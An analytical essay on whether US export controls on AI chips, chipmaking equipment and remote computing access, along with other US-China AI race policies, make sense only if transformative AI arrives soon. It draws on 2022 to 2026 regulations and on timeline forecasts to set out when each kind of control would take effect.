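# Whether AI Export Controls and Race Policies Depend on Short Timelines

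## The controls, the race policies and the forecasts

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. It has also adopted other policies meant to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI. Many arguments for these policies include the assumption that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. Transformative AI means AI with effects on the economy or on military power comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

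Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Short timelines put that level within about five years, and long timelines put it decades away. Some serious forecasters expect the first and others the second, and a policy that suits one future may be wasteful or harmful in the other.

### Licences, chips and rented computing power

The permission is an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the licensing rules and decides on applications. How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on its review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant a licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, refusal is the default, and case-by-case review has no default. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)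 describes a rule that required licences worldwide, with a presumption of approval for many countries, up to a cap, and a presumption of denial for more sensitive ones. Officials can therefore open or close the trade in a chip by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

A firm in one foreign country may need a licence to resell a chip to another country. A firm may also need one to ship goods to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China.

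Chips matter because training and running AI models take a lot of arithmetic. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers repeatedly until its output fits a vast body of data, and the finished model needs more arithmetic for every request. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many multiplications at once. The most advanced models need large clusters of them, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) notes. A developer with worse chips can still link more of them together, but that takes more money, electricity and engineering time.

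Estimates of the American advantage in compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) are rough. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article from the spring of 2026, puts it at about ten to one and says it has produced a lead of about seven months in what models can do. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, or five to one, though the two estimates differ in date and perhaps in what they count. If Transformer's figures are roughly right, a very large advantage in hardware produces a lead of months rather than years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that better algorithms now let Chinese laboratories work around the shortage, with DeepSeek as its main example. But Transformer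 points out that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his firm's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Both claims can be true, since a firm can adapt to a shortage and still suffer from it.

Controls on chips limit what Chinese firms can buy. Controls on equipment cover the machines, parts and software that a chip factory needs, which limits what China can make for itself. Neither stops a Chinese company from paying a data centre in a third country for time on American chips and training its model over the internet. Controls on remote access address this by attaching the licence requirement to the data centre's customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can therefore need a new authorisation when their use changes.

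### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first of the present controls. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarizes them as covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain those chips, and certain items for making semiconductors. On 17 October 2023 BIS released two more rules, one for chips and one for equipment. It explained them as limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". In giving that reason, BIS did not mention any date or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work). Someone who supports the controls only because of missiles and codebreaking does not need to believe that AGI will arrive soon.

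In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data, to its export controls and extended them to more products made abroad. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, summarises the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry. Delaying AI development is useful if something important happens during the delay, while the health of an industry matters over decades.

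The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how it imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips and sorted countries into groups. Eighteen allies could buy without limit. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country received a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capability, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the older controls on China stayed in force.

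In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to Chinese buyers, and a January 2026 rule implemented the decision. Chatham House describes the result as a broad relaxation with a 25 per cent tariff, while Congress was pressing for tighter controls.

Most recently, the US has tightened its controls again. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule on remote access. Its main purpose, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

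An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) traces the authority to issue such rules to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS issued interim final rules in 2022, 2023, 2024 and January 2025. The US government can tighten a control within weeks and abandon it within months, much faster than anyone can plan a chip factory.

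### The other race policies

Export controls are one of several race policies, which supporters justify by the need to reach advanced AI before China does. Another is deregulation. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and in December 2025 he ordered federal action against state AI laws. A third is the emergency build-out of power stations and data centres, with faster permits and the use of federal land. Crash programmes are a fourth. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style effort to reach AGI, and a year later the White House invoked the same precedent for the Genesis Mission, its programme for AI in science. Supporters also use the race argument to oppose slowing down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when Dario Amodei, head of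 the AI company Anthropic, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, several rival laboratories backed him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. Its main milestone for most of 2026 was the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median is the date a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

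In its August edition, the AI Futures Project also clarified an assumption that earlier editions had left vague. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Regulation or a war over Taiwan would therefore make the actual date later than forecast.

The group's simplest model shows how much hangs on numbers that nobody measures well. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The model assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months until U reaches the level of an automated coder, U\*. Starting from today's value U₀, the wait is

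t = d × log₂[(U\* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. With a present speed-up of 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the same formula gives the spring of 2030. The forecasters do not fully trust the model either. Brendan Halstead, one of the three, thought the full version too confident. He cut its probabilities for an automated coder to 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, which left a one-in-five chance that it would take more than eight years from August.

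On 5 November METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published the result of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do the research. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

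Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

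There are good reasons not to base a decade of policy on that update. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Under their most aggressive model, an acceleration as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4 per cent chance, so the model's forecasts should carry wide error bars in both directions.

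Other data suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not released comparable detail, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they looked at. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry most about AI catastrophe, the consensus is that the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

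The forecasts at the long end of the range come from a larger panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

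Multiplying the quarter by the 80 per cent puts the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly one in five. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of something similar before 2028. The definitions differ, and the panel's includes a price limit, but wording doesn't account for a gap that size, so the two groups disagree about how fast AI will advance.

The panel's larger size does not make it safe to side with either. Its experts expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. A policymaker in late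 2026 has to take seriously both a date next year and a date in the 2050s.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline forecasts when AI will reach a stated level, while takeoff speed is how fast AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Human-level AI might arrive in 2028 and improve gradually for fifteen years, or arrive in 2045 and far surpass human ability within months. A country's seven-month lead at the start would cover a small part of the takeoff in the first case, but could cover most of it in the second.

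The disagreement about takeoff is largely about what happens once AI can do AI research. Faster research might produce better AI, which speeds up research again, or the process might stall for lack of chips, data or time to run experiments. People interpret the same measurements of AI's research ability very differently, so METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to find where they disagree. The AI Futures Project forecasts takeoff separately from arrival. In August it lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, after changing its model to account for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect.

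The two questions share evidence. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the milestones will come sooner and a fast takeoff is more likely. People who change their minds because of such news tend to revise both beliefs together, and an argument for a policy can shift from the claim that the milestones are near to the claim that takeoff will be fast without anyone noticing.

AI's effects on society can also come before or after AGI. The panel that put AGI around 2050 gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact would match or exceed that of agriculture by 2040. Conversely, a system could pass every test of human-level ability years before firms and armies reorganise around it.

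### How a policy can depend on a forecast

A policy can "depend on short timelines" in several senses, and the consequences of being wrong differ among them.

Whether chip controls help or harm the United States may depend on when transformative AI arrives, so controls based on a wrong forecast could backfire. Suppose the controls hold back Chinese AI for eight years, but the pressure leaves China afterwards with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have built. The controls will have helped the United States if transformative AI arrives in year four, but they may have helped China if it arrives in year twenty.

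The arrival date of advanced AI often affects only how much a policy helps. Lifland and colleagues think that if a laboratory trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe. Better security at the laboratories is worth more in that case than if the recipe is twenty years away, but a government is right to spend money on it either way. If it has the wrong date, it will spend too much or too little.

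The forecast date can also determine when to act without changing whether the action is worthwhile. The same forecasters say it is urgent to pause or slow frontier development if the superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. Someone who shares their fears but expects it in 2045 could support the same pause two decades later. A pause based on the wrong date would either hold back development while there is little danger or come too late.

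One policy can depend on the date in more than one of these ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail with no fallback should the crucial events come later. A government can easily avoid both faults when the date changes only how much a policy is worth. When the date decides whether the policy helps or harms, no single version can avoid both, and the government has to bet on a date or find a policy it can reverse.

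## The argument from a critical window

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, appealed to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They wrote that because of the controls on chipmaking equipment, China would probably need "years if not decades" to catch up in chips, which could give the United States "a head start during a critical window". They argued that because gains in AI would probably build on one another, whoever advanced most in the next four years would be "in a much stronger position in the decades that follow".

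A critical window, in this sense, is a limited period in which a lead in AI decides long-run power. Chatham House regards the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week after the article, as the fullest attempt to use America's hold on chips to preserve such a lead. Later that month Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, explained the reasoning at more length. Together the two pieces contain an argument with five premises:

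1. Transformative AI will arrive by a certain date, most likely in 2026 or 2027.
2. Compute largely decides which country gets there first.
3. Export controls keep the compute gap (the ratio of American to Chinese computing power) wide until then.
4. The country in the lead at that point can turn its lead into a lasting advantage.
5. The controls cost less than that advantage is worth.

Only the first premise contains a date, and Amodei has hardly moved it. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 he thought powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. The premise about the compute gap contains a duration instead. Let S be the time when a control starts to hold back Chinese AI, E the time when China's own chips close the gap, and T the time when transformative AI arrives. The control can do its job only if

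S ≤ T ≤ E.

The argument can therefore hold even if a forecast is wrong by several years, as long as T stays between the other two. Amodei and Pottinger quote the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, as saying that the restrictions will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chipmaking. If China needed that long to catch up, the "critical window" could be much longer than four years. The gap would last until at least 2035, so the United States would still be ahead if AI arrived in 2033.

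The premises about compute, lasting advantage, and costs don't specify a date. Someone can accept short timelines and still reject the first two. The premise about costs, however, becomes harder to defend the longer the advantage takes to arrive, because firms lose sales to China every year while the advantage arrives only once.

### Why compute might decide the race

Amodei's case for compute starts from scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI models as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods make each of these results cheaper, but developers still spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model. If both countries learn the same new method, both get better models, and the one that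 can spend ten times as much stays 20 percentage points ahead.

That is why Amodei did not think DeepSeek's cheap models weakened the case for controls. He guessed that the cost of a given result was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 20 months to match the leader's present results, even if its budget never grew. American models' actual lead seems to be much shorter, about seven months by the estimate that accompanied the ten-to-one figure for compute. Chinese developers are adding chips as well as improving their methods, and some may have more than the average Chinese budget.

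Amodei also relied on his estimate that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei argued that smugglers might hide a trade of that size, but not one of $10 billion or $100 billion. In his view, only the United States and its allies will have powerful AI, at least for a time, if controls keep China below that threshold, and both sides will have it if the controls fail.

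Compute could matter even if China copied the best American model on the day of its release. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a March 2025 brief by Mikołaj Barczentewicz for the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel on this point. Patel says that training a model achieves almost nothing by itself, and that the economic growth and military power come from running it, which takes a great deal of compute. A country with a tenth of the chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies. This is a stronger reason for controls than the race to train first, because it would still hold if China stole the model.

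Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The word "controllable" is important because the United States has no comparable way to deny China engineers or electricity.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, accepts compute as the right measure but disputes how to count it. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. He argued that these totals matter little, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American one. He thought China could already do that for training runs on about 100,000 chips and might keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. He expected China's combined supply of smuggled chips, chips weakened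 for export and Chinese-made chips to fall short only when a single model takes millions of chips, which he expected by 2030.

On this account, export controls would do little about AI that arrives in 2027 and a good deal about AI that arrives in 2032, which reverses the usual link between controls and short timelines. Harithas and Amodei agree that a project needing millions of chips would be very hard for China. They disagree about whether the decisive system will need that many if it comes soon. This disagreement is unresolved, and a forecast of the arrival date would not be enough to resolve it.

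Harithas's shortcut also requires Beijing to concentrate its chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, finds no concerted move by the Chinese government to do so, and notes that AI+, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI. China may have been able to match an American training run without intending to. But if Beijing came to share Washington's view of AGI, it could decide to concentrate the chips China already has.

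### Turning a lead into an advantage

Amodei is more careful about what a lead would bring than many people who repeat his argument. He writes that it is unclear whether an American monopoly would last, but that there is "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI. How likely that is depends on takeoff speed, which a forecast of the arrival date does not predict.

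The independent writer Gwern asked in 2024 what a country would do with a one-year lead. Once the leader shows that AGI is possible, its rivals know the goal can be reached, and they can borrow or steal much of the method. The leader then has millions of AI workers and a year to use them. It might sabotage a rival's programme, at the risk of a war, but if it is unwilling to go that far, that rival may have its own AGI when the year is over. This question is a problem for the window argument whenever AGI arrives, so a better forecast wouldn't answer it.

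A defensive version of the argument avoids the problem. Amodei fears that if the two countries had equal AI, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its larger industrial base, take a commanding lead. The controls would then be meant to stop China from dominating, and the United States would not have to achieve anything permanent during its year ahead. But this version requires the compute gap to last longer. If equal AI would be dangerous in 2028, it would presumably still be dangerous in 2038, so controls that only delay equality would not remove the danger.

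Anthropic's later statements use "window" to mean the period in which governments can still secure a lead, rather than, as in 2025, the period in which a lead would count most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that democracies have only a limited period in which to set the terms of the competition. According to HODL FM, a news site that quotes the paper, Anthropic thinks that prompt action could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that the opportunity may not last. The chance to secure a lead may be closing now even if the lead will not matter for twenty years, and in that case urgency about the controls is not evidence of when AI will arrive.

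### If the date is wrong

Several critics accept that the argument holds if AI comes soon, but object that it fails if AI comes late. ICLE makes this case most fully. If transformative AI arrives within two to three years, it argues, denying China chips limits how much AI China can run when that matters most. If transformative AI takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls may mainly have cost American firms revenue and sped up their replacement. Patel, whom the brief also quotes on this point, expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI achieves something important soon.

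ICLE takes no side on the forecast and asks officials to state theirs openly. But its two scenarios do not cover AI that arrives between year three and year ten. Whether controls work in that period depends on how fast China's chip industry grows. If China needs nine years to catch up, controls still work for AI that arrives in year eight.

Advocates of controls largely accept that the gap will close. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra sees almost no chance of stopping China from replacing foreign chips with its own, whatever the United States sells it. He thinks the question is what to do until then. So the two sides agree that E exists but disagree about when it comes and how much the controls bring it forward.

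Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applies the conditional to the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing that sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Brookings traces such reactions to a belief about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence were a few years away and only the best American chips could produce it, a blockade might have made sense, because a short delay for China would have given the United States a permanent advantage. Otherwise, controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

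Both sides accept that much in chip policy depends on whether AI accelerates toward superintelligence or plateaus. Brookings takes this premise from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who called the H200 decision "nuts". Sullivan and Tal Feldman had written about it a month earlier. Brookings read the evidence as pointing to a plateau, but measurements published since February make that reading hard to sustain.

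Brookings fairly concludes that a plateau would remove the justification for the *toughest possible* controls. Milder controls could still be justified, since BIS defended its 2023 rules by citing military uses of chips and gave no date for AGI. The window argument also doesn't require superintelligence, because AI could change the balance of military power while remaining worse than people at many things.

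The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar conditional argument in January 2025, when the Diffusion Rule was new. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, he described the rule as five bets that all had to succeed. The two bets about technology were that more compute will keep producing better AI, and that AGI is close and will be self-reinforcing. The others were that export controls can keep chips from China, that BIS has the staff and information to run a worldwide licensing scheme, and that the Trump administration would want it. His confidence fell quickly as he went down the list, because BIS lacked staff and good data, and physical goods are harder to trace than bank payments.

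Farrell argues that if AGI does not arrive by 2027, an American lead will probably matter less and end sooner, because AI will be less useful and unable to improve itself. This conflates when AGI arrives with how fast takeoff is. If AGI arrived in 2040 and takeoff was fast, a lead in 2040 would matter enormously and a lead in 2027 hardly at all. Farrell also admits that if AGI is near, the United States can get a good deal wrong and still stay ahead for long enough. Short timelines make the controls more valuable and bad administration less damaging, since a leaky rule has to work for only a few years.

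### Too late or irrelevant

A more sweeping objection is that chip policy fails on both short and long timelines. If transformative AI comes soon, it is too late to act, because factories and power stations take years to build and the location of the chips that will matter in 2028 is already more or less fixed. If AI comes gradually, adding, say, between 1 and 5 per cent to annual growth by 2030, it matters little who owns the chips, because the technology would spread around the world long before the extra growth gave any country a decisive advantage.

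The second half of the dilemma rests on ordinary economics. Chips are a form of capital, and capital tends to move to where it earns most. A ban on selling them works like a heavy tax, and smuggling will continue as long as it is profitable enough. Chips can also be used remotely. If Chinese factories are allowed to use AI agents and American ones are not, the Chinese factories will rent them and grow, wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it. A government that wanted the benefits of AI would then do better to help its own firms adopt it than to worry about who owns the chips.

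Defenders of the controls reply that the controls can matter if advanced AI arrives at any time from 2025 to 2035, not just by 2027, because China is unlikely to catch up in advanced chipmaking before about 2035. They also argue that a country's use of AI depends on the chips it owns. A country with few chips cannot train many models or run many copies of them, and a foreign supplier can cut off the country's access to rented chips. Controls can also work even if some chips get through. If the United States had ten times the compute and China had equally good models, American firms could still run ten times as many AI agents. Sanctions on Russian oil were also imperfect, but Russia still had to sell at a discount of $15 to $20 a barrel.

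After the exchange, the critic who had put forward the dilemma called the matter very unclear, asked for explicit models of how each policy would work on each timeline, and accepted that chips are not a simple commodity like oil. The critic's largest concession was that export controls on chips probably would matter, though policy on chip production, which the original argument had treated together with export controls, still might not. The critic still maintained that if new equipment controls affect AI only from around 2030, they are no use to someone who expects the decisive events in 2029.

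The inequality S ≤ T ≤ E shows why that concession is right. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed about five years to produce chips there. At that pace, a factory announced now would start production in late 2031, whereas a chip control can affect AI systems within a year or two. On any short timeline, lateness is therefore a serious objection to new factories, but it defeats a new chip control only if AI arrives almost at once.

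Some forecasters expect advanced AI very soon. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a chip rule from November 2026 will barely have begun to work. But the United States has restricted chip exports since 2022, and the compute gap that would matter in 2027 already exists. Keeping that gap can be worthwhile even if it is too late to widen it. The benefit is limited on such a short timeline, though, because chips that China bought tomorrow would also take time to contribute to a new model. China could use them to run existing models sooner, so suddenly relaxing the controls would help it more with running AI than with training it.

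The claim that chips are irrelevant on long timelines has a different weakness. It depends on late AI also being gradual. In a fast takeoff in 2045, who owns the chips that year could be decisive. The controls of 2026 would not matter by then unless China were still short of chips. So if AI arrives late, today's controls will be irrelevant mainly because China has had time to catch up, and only sometimes because compute has stopped mattering.

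How strong the argument remains after the dilemma depends on how likely AI is to arrive in the middle range. In Halstead's August forecast, an automated coder has a one in five chance of arriving between 2030 and 2035. The experts whose median for AGI was 2050 put the chance of AGI at any time before 2035 lower than that. A one in five chance that AI arrives while controls work at full strength is enough to justify a low-cost control, but it may not be enough to justify one that costs allies and chipmakers a great deal or hastens the end of the compute gap it protects.

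## How soon controls reduce China's computing power

### From a rule to a later model

A new BIS export control takes time to affect Chinese AI. Suppose a rule stops a Chinese company from buying 10,000 chips. The company would have spent 6 to 12 months buying and installing them, and another 6 to 18 months developing and training a model on them. The rule therefore first affects a model that the company would have released a year or two later. The effect on running existing models comes sooner.

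The company also keeps the chips it already has, so a ban on sales only stops it from adding more. That still matters a great deal when computing power is growing quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, forecast before the November rule that China's AI compute would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, adds that about 65 per cent of the 2027 total would be American-designed chips. If China somehow added nothing in 2027, it would end the year with about half the forecast amount.

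A control on remote access works faster because it can take away chips that Chinese firms are already using. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and gave data centres that already served large Chinese customers 90 days to get permission. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer that prefers to rent compute overseas, usually releases a major model every six months. According to a person familiar with the company, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The same person thought its next flagship might slip to the middle of 2027, about eight months after the rule took effect.

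Controls on chipmaking equipment take much longer to work. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes, use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping one to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. This had little effect at first because SMIC was not yet making chips that needed such a machine. By about 2023 the effect was clear, because SMIC had to expose the same layer several times on older machines to make more advanced chips. This takes longer and spoils more of the output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC began to mass-produce in 2018.

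Controls on chipmaking equipment imposed now would probably start to limit Chinese chip production around the end of the decade, and Chinese models a year or two after that. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software take effect sooner than controls on equipment but later than controls on chips.

| New control imposed in November 2026 | What it affects first | When Chinese models first suffer |
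|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Chips that Chinese firms already rent | First half of 2027 |
| Chip sales | Chips they would have bought next | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Chips their suppliers would have made | Around 2030 or later |

These dates are rough, but they differ enough to matter for policy. Of the three controls, only a remote-access rule can have much effect if transformative AI arrives in 2027. Someone who expects it around 2030 has good reason to support new limits on chip sales but little reason to put diplomatic effort into new equipment controls. For someone who expects it in 2035, equipment controls matter most, because by then China could be making most of the chips it uses.

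The delays also apply to relaxing a control. If officials let Chinese firms rent computing power freely again, the firms could recover it within weeks. If officials lifted the ban on EUV machines, SMIC would need years to install them and learn to use them well. A government unsure of its forecast can therefore experiment more safely with rental rules than with EUV sales, because it could not take back machines already in Chinese factories.

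### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Before November, Chinese companies could apparently rent American chips abroad legally. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, so there is some doubt about its legal authority for the new rule.

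Under the new rule, anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other restricted countries. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, and capacity in linked data centres counts together. If a data centre's operator will not give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows a licence is necessary, according to Legal 500.

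TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that a chip comes under the main control at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. An H100 has more than three times that. The threshold for data centres is 760 chips, which news reports usually round to 750. This is low by industry standards, since DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips are about 65 times as many. A Chinese developer could do useful research below the threshold, but it could not train a leading model there or serve one to a large public.

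ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* models how many months the rule could delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of compute. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the ones suited to training the best models. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. If that relation holds throughout, the rule would have to stop more than half of the rented compute to cause a six-month delay.

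Whether it stops that much depends on BIS, which will decide applications case by case and has not published its criteria. BIS also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social network. ChinaTalk reports that the company behind the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single technology company, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, it could cover much of that capacity. But three sites in Johor account for about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that researchers have tracked to likely Chinese tenants, so inspectors could focus on a few sites.

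### How large the compute gap is

No government publishes a count of China's AI chips. Analysts estimate the total in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100's. This measure leaves out differences in memory and software.

In the spring of 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts estimated China's computing power, one from the supply of chips and the other from demand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up the chips that Chinese firms had bought legally, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria would have been shocked if that figure turned out to be precise. In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses require 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding a training cluster raised his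 estimate to 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, which also implies a total of about 2.8 million.

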